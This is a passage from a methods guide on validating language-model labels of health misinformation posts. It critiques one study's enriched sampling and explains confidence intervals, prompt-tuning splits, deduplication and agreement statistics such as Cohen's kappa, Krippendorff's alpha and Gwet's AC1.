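### Why the cancer study's rates do not carry over

Pessianzadeh and colleagues enriched their sample because misinformation was rare and their experts had limited time. At 2% prevalence, the experts would have had to read about 8,000 random posts to find as many misinformation posts as they found in the enriched sample of 400.

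The team first ran Qwen, a freely downloadable model, on all 134,213 posts, and it flagged 1,813. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled those posts, along with 1,813 random posts that Qwen had cleared. All three models confirmed 369 of Qwen's flagged posts. The experts labelled 200 of these 369 and 200 that all four models had cleared. The final labels were 161 misinformation, 235 not misinformation and 4 unclear.

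GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the sample, had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.83 on the 390 posts not used as prompt examples. Those rates are consistent with GPT-4o flagging 153 of the 156 misinformation posts and clearing 194 of the 234 other posts.

A specificity of 0.83 means that the model wrongly flags 17% of posts that are not misinformation. At that rate, GPT-4o would have flagged at least 17% of the whole collection, or nearly 23,000 of the 133,813 posts that the experts had not labelled. It flagged 2,933, or 2.19%. Its specificity in the collection would be about 98% even if all of those flags were wrong, and higher if any were right.

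The sampling explains the gap. Of the 200 posts that all four models had flagged, at least 39 did not get a final label of misinformation. Those posts probably account for most of GPT-4o's 40 false alarms. They made up about a sixth of the sample's posts without misinformation, but posts that all four models wrongly flag are very rare in the collection.

Sensitivity is probably wrong in the other direction. The experts saw no posts on which the four models disagreed, although at least one of the other models had rejected 1,444 of Qwen's 1,813 flagged posts. Results from GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, the two models the team finally chose, suggest that the test included almost none of the borderline posts that were common in the full collection. The published rates imply that at least one of the two flagged 196 posts in the sample, and both flagged 189 (96%) of them. In the full collection,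 at least one flagged 4,883 posts, but both flagged only 35% of them.

Misinformation that every model missed could matter even more, because the models cleared so many posts. The kappa of 0.78 between the experts' final labels and the four models' shared labels suggests that roughly two to four of the 200 cleared posts contained misinformation. At the same rate, about 1,300 to 2,600 of the 132,400 posts that Qwen cleared would contain misinformation, which is similar to the number that Qwen flagged.

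GPT-4o missed three misinformation posts in the sample. If all three were among the 200 cleared posts, each would represent about 660 posts in the collection, and GPT-4o's sensitivity in the collection would be at most 60%. If none were, it could be much higher. Three posts are too few to settle the question, but the sample's sensitivity of 0.98 is weak evidence of sensitivity in the collection.

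Pessianzadeh and colleagues warn that their scores may not apply to the full collection and that choosing posts by consensus may leave out ambiguous ones. They could have measured precision with little work by having the experts label 100 random posts from the 2,933 that GPT-4o flagged. At least 2,764 of those were outside the group that all four models had flagged, so the existing expert labels provide little evidence about them. Measuring sensitivity would take more work, mainly on posts where the models disagreed and on a larger random sample of cleared posts.

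### How many posts are enough

Sensitivity is the share of misinformation posts that the model finds, so how precisely it can be estimated depends on how many such posts the sample contains. In the illustrative table for Anik and colleagues' study, the model found 28 of 34, or 82%. With a different 34 posts, it might have found 25 or 31. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For 28 of 34, the interval is roughly 66% to 92%, so the model might miss as many as one misinformation post in three or as few as one in twelve.

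The formula taught in most introductory courses would give 70% to 95%, which is too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. With 100 items, its "95%" intervals included the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, used here, or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method works roughly as if the model had found two more posts and missed two more, which lowers the range's midpoint from 82% to 79%. SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate it.

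The table below shows how the interval narrows as the number of misinformation posts grows. The last column gives the random sample size needed to find that many at 2% prevalence.

| Misinformation posts in sample | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 53% to 98% | 400 |
| 34 | 28 | 66% to 92% | 1,700 |
| 100 | 82 | 73% to 88% | 5,000 |
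| 200 | 164 | 76% to 87% | 10,000 |

Precision works the same way, except that its interval depends on the number of flagged posts checked. If annotators checked 100 flagged posts and confirmed 82, the interval for precision would be 73% to 88%. The interval for kappa requires a different calculation.

A team can choose its sample size by asking what result would change its plans. Suppose it will use the labels only if sensitivity is at least 75%. If the model found 28 of 34 misinformation posts, the team still couldn't tell whether sensitivity met that threshold. Finding 164 of 200, a similar rate, would probably be enough to show that it did.

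These intervals account only for random sampling error. For GPT-4o's 153 out of 156, the interval is 94% to 99%, but that range holds only if those 156 posts were typical of all the misinformation in the collection. Labelling more posts chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would not correct any bias in the selection.

### Keeping tuning posts out of the test

Researchers usually try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with human labels. That prompt's score on those labels overstates how well it will do on new posts, even though the model never trained on them. Fang and colleagues call this effect the winner's curse. Suppose ten prompts would each label 80% of posts correctly in the long run, and a team tries them all on the same 100 posts. If their errors were unrelated, the luckiest would score about 86% on average. Real prompts tend to make many of the same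 errors, so the boost is usually smaller.

One recommendation is to split the labelled posts into three parts: 10% to 20% for writing and revising prompts, 40% to 60% for choosing among the finished prompts, and 20% to 30% for testing the chosen prompt once. If the team rewrites the prompt because the final score is disappointing, it has used the test posts for tuning and needs new ones for the next test.

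The same applies to revising a codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) used 172 documents to decide how to revise a codebook about politicians claiming credit, then compared the versions on 321 others. They did not use the results of that comparison to change the planned revisions.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, compared 21 models, each with zero to five examples per label, on the same 390 posts, for a total of 126 combinations. They then chose two and reported their scores from that same comparison. The leading combinations scored within about a percentage point of one another, so choosing them this way probably raised the reported scores only slightly, especially compared with the effect of the sampling.

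When misinformation is scarce, splitting the posts leaves few examples of it for the final test. If a team has 161 misinformation posts and reserves a quarter for the test, it will measure sensitivity on about 40, and the interval will be nearly as wide as the one for 34. A small team may do better to write its prompt using posts from the pilot round, compare only two or three versions, and save most of its labels for the test.

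### Duplicates and repeat authors

A split fails if copies of the same post end up on both sides. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined 20 social-media datasets in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* and found duplicates in 18. Datasets built by keyword search tended to have the most. In one vaccine dataset, two posts with different ID numbers used the same words to warn that the COVID-19 vaccine "LITERALLY changes your DNA".

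The researchers then removed training posts that closely matched test posts and retrained the classifiers. On a set of Twitter rumours, the classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 62.6 to 43.0. The change was small on most of the other datasets. The rumour dataset had only 818 posts, so a few copies could affect it more. A team should remove copies and near-copies before splitting its posts, and keep other closely related items on the same side of the split. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, for example, did this with all the synthetic examples built from the same test case.

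Duplicate posts also make a sample look more informative than it is. If a sample includes ten copies of one false claim about vaccines, the model will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong, so they provide about as much information as one post. Multiple posts by one author cause a milder version of this problem, because people repeat their claims and style.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses a standard formula for this loss of information. If each author wrote *m* of the *n* posts in a sample, the sample is worth about

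*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent posts. Here *r* measures how similar the model's results are on posts by the same author, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 posts from 20 authors, five each, and an *r* of 0.5, the sample is worth only 33 independent posts.

The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks language models several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, as losing almost nine-tenths of the questions would.

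Repeat authors are unlikely to matter much in a random sample from a forum with thousands of users. They are a greater risk in an enriched sample, because a few people who keep promoting the same remedy may have written many of the flagged posts. Taking one post per author avoids the problem but gives prolific authors less weight than they have in the collection. If the study is about the collection as it is, the team can keep all the sampled posts and calculate the interval with a method that groups them by author.

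## Computing percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Once people have labelled the sampled posts, the team measures how well two sets of labels match. The calculation is the same whether the team is comparing two annotators or the model with the final labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of posts that have the same label in both sets.

Percent agreement can mislead because two raters will match on many posts even if their labels are unrelated. Suppose two annotators each label 5 posts out of 100 as misinformation, but never the same post. They match on the other 90 posts, so their percent agreement is 90%. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two raters who each picked 5% of items at random would match on 90.5% of them, so these annotators agreed slightly less often than random picking would predict. If the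 raters each picked 2% at random, they would match on 96%.

Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, gives another example with 100 subjects. One observer answers "yes" for 20 subjects and "no" for the rest. A second observer also answers "yes" for 20, 10 of them the same subjects, and a third answers "no" for all 100. The second and third observers each have 80% agreement with the first. Cohen's kappa is 0.37 for the second observer and 0 for the third, whose answers don't depend on the subjects.

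### The formula, step by step

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. The formula is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, as a share between 0 and 1. Pe is the chance agreement, the share of posts on which the two raters would match if each labelled independently at their own usual rate. The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance, since perfect agreement is 1.

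In the illustrative table of 101 posts, the model's label and the final label are both "misinformation" for 28 posts and both "not" for 61. Each set of labels contains 34 "misinformation" and 67 "not".

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement (Po) | (28 + 61) / 101 | 0.881 |
| Chance match on "misinformation" | (34 / 101) × (34 / 101) | 0.113 |
| Chance match on "not" | (67 / 101) × (67 / 101) | 0.440 |
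| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.113 + 0.440 | 0.553 |
| Kappa | (0.881 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) | 0.73 |

The second and third steps multiply the rates because they assume that the model and the people label posts independently. If the model flagged 34% of posts without regard to their content, it would flag about 34% of the posts that people call misinformation. Those posts make up 34% of the sample, so the model and the people would both flag about 11.6% of all posts (34% of 34%).

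The same calculation can be done with counts of posts. Chance alone would produce about 56 matches out of 101. The labels matched on 89, which is 33 more than chance, and perfect agreement would have been 45 more than chance. Kappa is 33 divided by 45.

Kappa is negative when agreement is below the chance level, as for the two annotators who never chose the same post: (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Bland shows that kappa is always lower than percent agreement unless agreement is perfect, so a kappa of 0.73 alongside 88% agreement is no cause for alarm.

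Swapping the two raters leaves kappa unchanged. This suits a comparison of two annotators, but when a team scores a model, kappa treats the model's labels and the final labels the same way.

If the sample is stratified, the team should weight each checked post by the number of posts it represents before calculating kappa, so that the table represents the whole collection. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the raw counts from the 400 checked posts give a kappa of 0.445. The weighted counts give 0.556, close to the 0.564 that the team would get by checking every post.

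### How uncertain kappa is

A different 101 posts would have given a somewhat different kappa. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Bland gives a simple formula for it, where n is the number of posts:

standard error = √( Po × (1 − Po) / ( n × (1 − Pe)² ) )

For the running example, the standard error is √( 0.881 × 0.119 / ( 101 × 0.447² ) ), or 0.072. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa, so it runs from 0.59 to 0.88. The classifier's true kappa with people could therefore be much lower or much higher than the 0.73 estimated from Anik and colleagues' sample.

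The table shows how the interval would narrow if a larger sample had the same agreement and the same share of misinformation.

| Posts | Standard error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.072 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.036 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 0.018 | 0.70 to 0.77 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many posts. With only 101 posts, small differences between kappas mean little. In the running example, the best and worst pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.75 and 0.67, but the number of posts they agreed on differed by only four.

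The simple formula is an approximation. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, reported that the formula Cohen published in 1960 was wrong and tended to overstate the standard error. Their fuller formula uses every cell of the table, so it accounts for how the disagreements are distributed. In their example of 200 cases and three categories, it reduces the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. On the 101 posts, both formulas give 0.072, so the simple one is good enough for checking a published kappa by hand. A team reporting its own results should use the fuller one.

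Both formulas become unreliable when there are few disagreements. Bland suggests having more than about five agreements and more than about five disagreements. Suppose two annotators agree on 98 of 100 posts and each labels 10 as misinformation. Kappa is 0.89, and the simple formula gives an interval from 0.74 to 1.04, although kappa cannot exceed 1.

The bootstrap avoids this problem by using the sample itself to estimate how much kappa varies. For 101 posts, it works as follows:

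1. Draw 101 posts at random from the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all. Each post keeps all its labels.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat the process 1,000 times or more and sort the kappas from lowest to highest.
4. Drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The bootstrap takes a computer seconds, and it is the better choice when disagreements are few, when there are three or more annotators, or when the posts are not independent. If some authors wrote several posts, the team can resample authors instead of posts, keeping each author's posts together. In a stratified sample, the team can resample the flagged and unflagged groups separately and reapply the weights each time.

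However, the bootstrap cannot make up for a sample that is too small. If two annotators agree on all 30 posts in a sample, they will also agree on every post in each new set. The interval will then run from 1 to 1, even though the annotators would surely disagree on some posts eventually.

Some papers report a p-value for kappa instead of an interval. The p-value usually tests whether agreement is better than chance, which is a very easy test to pass for people who have read the same codebook. Bland describes ten analysts who classified 40 statements from family discussions as made in the role of an adult, a parent or a child. Their multi-rater kappa was a modest 0.43, but the p-value was below 0.001.

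### Recovering what a paper leaves out

Readers can often work backwards through these formulas to check reported results. Anik and colleagues reported a sample of 100 posts and agreement between pairs of annotators of 88.1%, 89.1% and 85.1%. With 100 posts, percent agreement has to be a whole number, so at least one of these details is wrong.

Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this kind of check into a general method in *The GRIM test*. The method multiplies the reported share by the sample size, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by the sample size again. If the result, rounded to the same number of decimals, differs from the published figure, that figure is incompatible with the sample size. A figure of 88.1% fails for a sample of 100, because 0.881 × 100 is 88.1, which rounds to 88, and 88 / 100 is 88.0%. It passes for a sample of 101, because 0.881 × 101 is 88.98, which rounds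 to 89, and 89 / 101 is 88.1%. The other two percentages fit 90 and 86 posts out of 101.

No other sample size below 201 fits all three percentages. A sample of 201 would be twice the size stated in the paper, so 101 is by far the most likely size. This check works for samples of up to 1,000 when percentages are reported to one decimal place. Free software described in scrutiny's *GRIM* guide can run the check and try nearby sample sizes.

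If a percentage and a sample size fail the test, they cannot both be correct, but the test does not show which is wrong or why. The cause may be harmless, such as rounding 101 to 100 in the text. Such errors are common. Brown and Heathers tested 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. They obtained the data for nine of the articles and confirmed an error in every one.

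The three percentages also show how often the annotators were unanimous. When three annotators choose between two labels and don't all agree, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The pairs disagreed 12, 11 and 15 times, or 38 in total, so the annotators split on 19 posts and were unanimous on the other 82. One annotator was the odd one out on 4 posts, and the others on 7 and 8, so no single annotator caused most of the disagreement.

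Published figures can also give a rough estimate of prevalence. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

Pe = (Po − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

With observed agreement of 0.881 and a kappa of 0.73, chance agreement between the model and the final labels is (0.881 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 0.56. Because the paper rounds kappa to two decimal places, chance agreement could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.57. If the model and the people labelled the same share of posts, p, as misinformation, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². A share of one third gives 0.556, so about a third of the sample was probably misinformation.

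The calculation cannot distinguish one third from two thirds, because swapping the labels gives the same answer. One third is more plausible here because the classifier flagged only a minority of posts. The model and the people may also have flagged different shares of the posts. Depending on how the 12 mismatches divide, the model flagged between about 25 and 40 of the 101 posts.

Even this wide range helps to check how the team drew the sample. The classifier flagged 831 posts in the rest of the collection. If it labelled the roughly 17,000 comments as well as the posts, it flagged about 4% of all items, and a random sample of 101 would contain about four flagged items. If it labelled only the posts, it flagged about a fifth of them, and a random sample would contain about 21, though 25 would not be unusual. The published kappa therefore suggests that the sample came from the posts alone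 or that the team included extra flagged posts. Anik and colleagues describe the sample only as "a random sample of 100 model-labeled posts".

### Scott's pi and a different idea of chance

Cohen's kappa uses a separate usual rate for each rater. Scott's pi, an older measure from 1955, uses the same main formula but pools both raters' labels to get a single rate. Pi and kappa are identical when both raters label the same share of posts as misinformation. On the 101 posts, both are 0.73.

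They differ when one rater applies a label much more often than the other. Suppose one annotator labels 60 of 100 posts as misinformation, and a second labels only 20 of those 60 as misinformation and none of the other 40. The annotators agree on 60 posts, the 20 that both label as misinformation and the 40 that neither does.

| | Rates used for chance | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
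| Cohen's kappa | 60% and 20% | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Scott's pi | 40% for both | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.17 |

Kappa is higher because its chance level allows for the annotators' different rates, whereas pi penalizes the full difference. Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice should depend on what the team wants to know. Kappa measures how much these two annotators agree beyond chance, while pi estimates this for any two people who might have done the job. Pi is therefore better for testing whether other people would produce the same labels with the codebook. The two values are usually close, and a large gap suggests that the annotators are reading the codebook differently.

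### Three or more annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. With three annotators, a team can calculate it for each pair and report the average, which is 0.72 for Anik and colleagues' validation sample. They also published the separate kappas, which let readers see whether one annotator disagrees with the other two more than they disagree with each other.

Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, measures agreement among any number of annotators with a single figure. Its observed agreement is the share of all pairs of labels that match. In the running example, the three pairs of annotators matched on 89, 90 and 86 of the 101 items, so observed agreement is 265 / 303, or 0.875. Its chance agreement is based on how often all the annotators together used each label. The paper doesn't report this, but if a third of the 303 labels were "misinformation", chance agreement would be 0.556 and Fleiss's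 kappa would be (0.875 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.72.

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. With two annotators it gives the same result as pi, so software may report slightly different values for "Cohen's kappa" and "Fleiss's kappa" on the same labels. Researchers should name the measure they used, because "kappa" alone could mean either.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

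alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The model's labels and the final labels total 202, of which 68 are "misinformation" and 134 are "not". The observed disagreement is 12 / 101, or 0.119. Two of the 202 labels drawn at random would differ 44.9% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.119 / 0.449, or 0.735. Pi for the same labels is 0.734. Alpha is slightly higher because it adjusts for the sample size, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows. For two labels and no missing data, alpha and Fleiss's kappa are practically interchangeable.

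Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in 81 simulated situations with 3 to 10 raters. The estimates hardly differed, but the accuracy of the intervals depended heavily on how they were calculated. The usual formula for Fleiss's kappa produced 95% intervals that often missed the true value, even with 1,000 items. Bootstrap intervals included the true value close to 95% of the time for both measures. A different bootstrap, proposed by Krippendorff and used in some popular software for alpha, included it only about 60% of the time in tests with 100 items. A team that reports an interval for alpha should therefore check that its software redraws whole posts, with all their labels, as in the steps above.

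### Missing labels and "unclear"

Annotators sometimes skip posts, and some teams assign only part of the sample to each person. Fleiss's kappa in its standard form requires the same number of labels for every post, so teams usually drop posts with missing labels. If five annotators each miss a random half of the posts, only about 3 posts in 100 will have all five labels. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, Fleiss's kappa was off by about a quarter on average when half the labels were missing.

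Krippendorff's alpha uses every post that has at least two labels, and in the same simulations its average error stayed below 1%. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers and 12 items in which 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, which alpha excludes because there is nothing to compare it with, and the other 40 labels are all used. A more recent paper, *Measuring agreement among several raters*, extends Fleiss's kappa to incomplete labels, but alpha is easier to find in existing software.

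Zapf and colleagues removed labels at random, but annotators are more likely to skip difficult posts. No formula can recover the disagreements those posts would have caused, so the paper should report the number of missing labels alongside alpha.

An "unclear" label raises the same issue. A team can count it as a third label or treat it as missing, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. They agree that 25 are misinformation and 55 are not, and they give opposite labels to 8. On each of the remaining 12, one annotator chooses "unclear" and the other gives a definite label. Each annotator chooses "unclear" six times, and six of the 12 definite labels are "misinformation" and six are "not misinformation".

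| Treatment of "unclear" | Posts counted | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a third label | 100 | 80% | 0.61 |
| As missing | 88 | 91% | 0.79 |

The lower figure measures how consistently the annotators used the whole codebook, and the higher one measures how well they agreed when both felt able to decide. Both are legitimate, and *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* reports agreement with and without the cases that its raters called "unassessable". Reporting only the higher figure would hide that the annotators failed to settle 12% of the posts.

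Alpha also has an advantage when one of three annotators chooses "unclear" and the team treats that label as missing. The other two labels still count toward alpha, whereas the standard Fleiss's kappa would exclude the post.

### Graded labels

Some codebooks use a scale, such as "false", "partly false" and "accurate". Ordinary kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between "false" and "partly false" as to one between "false" and "accurate". Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 to count the smaller disagreements less.

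Suppose two annotators use this scale on 100 posts and agree on 80 (20 false, 20 partly false and 40 accurate). They are one step apart on 18 posts (8 between "false" and "partly false", 10 between "partly false" and "accurate") and two steps apart on the other 2. The disagreements are evenly balanced in direction, so neither annotator is stricter. Under linear weights, a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step disagreement, so the observed disagreement is (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 100, or 0.11. The disagreement expected by chance, with the same weights, is 0.436. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.11 / 0.436, or 0.75.

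With quadratic weights, a one-step disagreement counts a quarter as much as a two-step one, and kappa is 0.80. Ordinary kappa is 0.69. All three figures describe the same 100 posts, so a paper has to state which weights it used. The team should choose the weights before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the ones that give the highest kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha can also account for the order of the categories. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, alpha is 0.74 when the five values are treated as unrelated categories and 0.82 when they are treated as ranks.

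A team that will reduce the scale to "misinformation" and "not misinformation" for its analysis should also report kappa for those two labels. Weighted kappa can be high even when annotators often disagree about the boundary between them, such as whether a partly false post counts as misinformation.

### When a rater uses only one label

Kappa is uninformative when a rater gives every post the same label. It is 0 if only one rater does this and undefined if both raters use the same single label. This can easily happen in small samples or when misinformation is rare, and it also happens when the sample contains only flagged posts.

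If two annotators read 50 random posts and correctly find no misinformation, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 1 and the denominator is therefore 0. If one annotator labels every post as misinformation and the other labels none, observed and chance agreement are both 0, so kappa is 0.

Software handles an undefined kappa in different ways. The *cohen_kappa_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular free Python library, returns "NaN" (not a number) with a warning, according to its documentation. Since version 1.9, users can choose a number for it to return instead. Choosing 1 would give the annotators a perfect score on a sample that never tested them on misinformation, while choosing 0 would suggest that they agreed no better than chance. Leaving kappa undefined and reporting the counts is more honest.

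If a team averages kappa across several health topics, one undefined value can make the whole average undefined, or the software may omit that topic without warning. Undefined values can also arise when computing bootstrap intervals if misinformation is rare. If both annotators label only one post in 100 as misinformation, and it is the same post, about 37% of the bootstrap samples will not contain it, and kappa will be undefined for those samples.

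## Interpreting a kappa value

Researchers often describe a kappa value with an adjective from a published scale. Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the best-known scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They created it to label levels of agreement in one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four groups, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, and their kappa was 0.21, which is "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for their cut-offs and called them "clearly arbitrary".

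In *Interrater reliability*, McHugh (2012) proposed a stricter scale for health research. Its cut-offs are within 0.01 of Landis and Koch's up to about 0.80, but most of its labels describe the same kappa as weaker agreement.

| Kappa, approximately | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
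| 0.81 to 0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

The kappa of 0.73 between Anik and colleagues' classifier and the final labels is therefore "substantial" on one scale and "moderate" on the other.

McHugh attributes the older scale to Cohen, though its labels and ranges are Landis and Koch's. She argues it is too lenient for medicine, where bad data can harm patients. She justifies her own cut-offs by treating kappa as a kind of correlation coefficient and squaring it to estimate the share of the data that is reliable. A kappa of 0.73 gives an estimate of 53%.

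This estimate can be far too low. Suppose half the posts in a sample are misinformation, and two annotators each mislabel 7% of posts, independently of one another. They will agree on 87% of posts and have a kappa of 0.74. Squaring the kappa gives an estimate of 55%, yet each annotator labelled 93% of the posts correctly. McHugh's concern about leniency is reasonable, but the percentages in her scale should not be read as accuracy.

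Krippendorff set thresholds for alpha instead of naming levels. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes his advice that it is customary to require at least 0.800, and that tentative conclusions are acceptable down to 0.667. He originally argued, in 1980, that relationships between two hand-labelled variables tend to be statistically insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. This ties the threshold to what researchers do with the labels, but significance also depends on the amount of data, and with 100,000 posts even unreliable labels can produce significant results. The alpha between Anik and colleagues' model and the final labels is 0.735, which by Krippendorff's thresholds is high enough only for tentative conclusions.

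Small samples make these adjectives even less dependable. The confidence interval for that kappa of 0.73 runs from 0.59 to 0.88, which spans "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale and "weak" to "strong" on McHugh's. Researchers can also choose the scale that makes their result look better. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* avoids this by applying both. Bland points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, which no general scale can take into account.

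### Why kappa falls when misinformation is rare

Two pairs of raters can have the same percent agreement but very different kappas. In each example in the table below, two raters label 100 posts and agree on 88. Each rater flags 6 posts that the other does not, so both flag the same number. Only the share of posts they flag changes between examples.

| Share each rater flags | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Chance agreement | Kappa |
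|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 12 | 44 | 50% | 0.76 |
| 34% | 28 | 12 | 60 | 55% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 4 | 12 | 84 | 82% | 0.33 |
| 7% | 1 | 12 | 87 | 87% | 0.08 |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises. When each rater flags half of the 100 posts, chance alone would produce 50 matches, and the raters achieve 38 of the 50 further matches possible. When each flags only 7 posts, chance alone would produce about 87 matches because both raters leave nearly all posts unflagged, so their 88 matches are only about one more than expected by chance.

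When each rater flags 50% of the posts as misinformation, they have 44 of their 50 flagged posts in common, but when each flags 7%, they have only one of seven in common.

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, illustrate the effect with counts modelled on a study of rheumatologists, who compared pairs of X-rays to judge whether joint damage had progressed. The rheumatologists agreed on 38 of 46 patients whether or not they knew the order of the X-rays. When they knew it, they saw progression in 80% of patients and kappa was 0.45. When they didn't, they saw progression in 37% and kappa was 0.63. A label that applies to nearly everything lowers kappa just as a rare one does.

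### When raters flag at different rates

Kappa also depends on whether the two raters flag equally often. In an earlier example, two annotators flagged 60 and 20 posts out of 100, gave the same label to 60 posts, and had a kappa of 0.29. If each had flagged 40 posts, with 20 in common, they would still agree on 60, but kappa would drop to 0.17 because chance agreement would be higher.

*On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* describes how two raters who apply a label at similar rates can get a lower kappa than two who apply it at different rates, even when both pairs have the same percent agreement. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this and to the effect of prevalence on kappa, and called both paradoxes.

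Unequal rates affect kappa much less when agreement is high. In the 34% row of the table above, if all 12 disagreements fall on one side, so that one rater flags 40 posts and the other 28, kappa rises by less than 0.01. Prevalence is the greater concern in a typical validation study. The number of posts each rater flagged is still worth publishing, because kappa can partly hide the problem when a model flags far more posts than people do.

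### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Several statisticians have proposed measures that avoid low values when one label is rare. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It fixes chance agreement at one half, whatever the raters' rates. For two labels, with Po as the observed agreement, the formula is

PABAK = 2 × Po − 1

Agreement of 88% always gives a PABAK of 0.76. PABAK is therefore percent agreement on a different scale, and it adds no information.

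Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (Po − Pg) / (1 − Pg), where Pg = 2 × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some posts and guess on the others, with equal odds for each label. When at least one rater guesses, the two agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of posts that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4 × π × (1 − π), reasoning that an even split between labels may be a sign of guessing. The estimate is 100% when raters flag half the posts and 26% when they flag 7%.

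The next table applies the measures to the same four cases. The last column gives the expected AC1 if the raters flagged posts at random.

| Share each rater flags | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | AC1 for random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 34% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 7% | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

AC1 rises as misinformation becomes rarer, even though the raters agree on a smaller share of the posts they flag. When misinformation makes up 7% of posts, an AC1 of 0.86 is barely better than random flagging would produce. PABAK has the same weakness, since random flagging at that rate gives a PABAK of 0.74. Kappa for random flagging is 0 in every row of the table.

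AC1 also depends on the number of labels in the codebook. In the formula from *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, chance agreement is the sum of π × (1 − π) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. Suppose the codebook in the 34% case also had an "unclear" label that neither rater used. If the software counted that label, AC1 would rise from 0.78 to 0.85 with the same answers from the raters, while kappa would stay at 0.73.

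### Is kappa unfair to rare labels?

Critics of kappa regard its low values for rare labels as a defect. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, describe "well documented statistical problems" with kappa and test AC1 as an alternative, using psychiatric interviews with 67 patients. Gwet was a co-author. McHugh also objects that kappa's estimate of chance treats raters as if they guessed on every item. Trained annotators who look up claims do not guess on every post. She cites a comparison of people and a machine checking blood samples for abnormalities, where agreement was 94.2% and kappa was 0.555, and says kappa gives a laboratory director too little information to decide whether the readings are good enough.

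A different criticism, from De Vet and colleagues, is that kappa doesn't tell doctors how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis, which is what a doctor wants to know. Kappa measures how well raters can tell patients apart within a particular group, so it depends on how varied that group is. They compare this to weighing people on scales that are off by half a kilogram. With the same error, the scales can distinguish one adult from another but are of little use for newborn babies.

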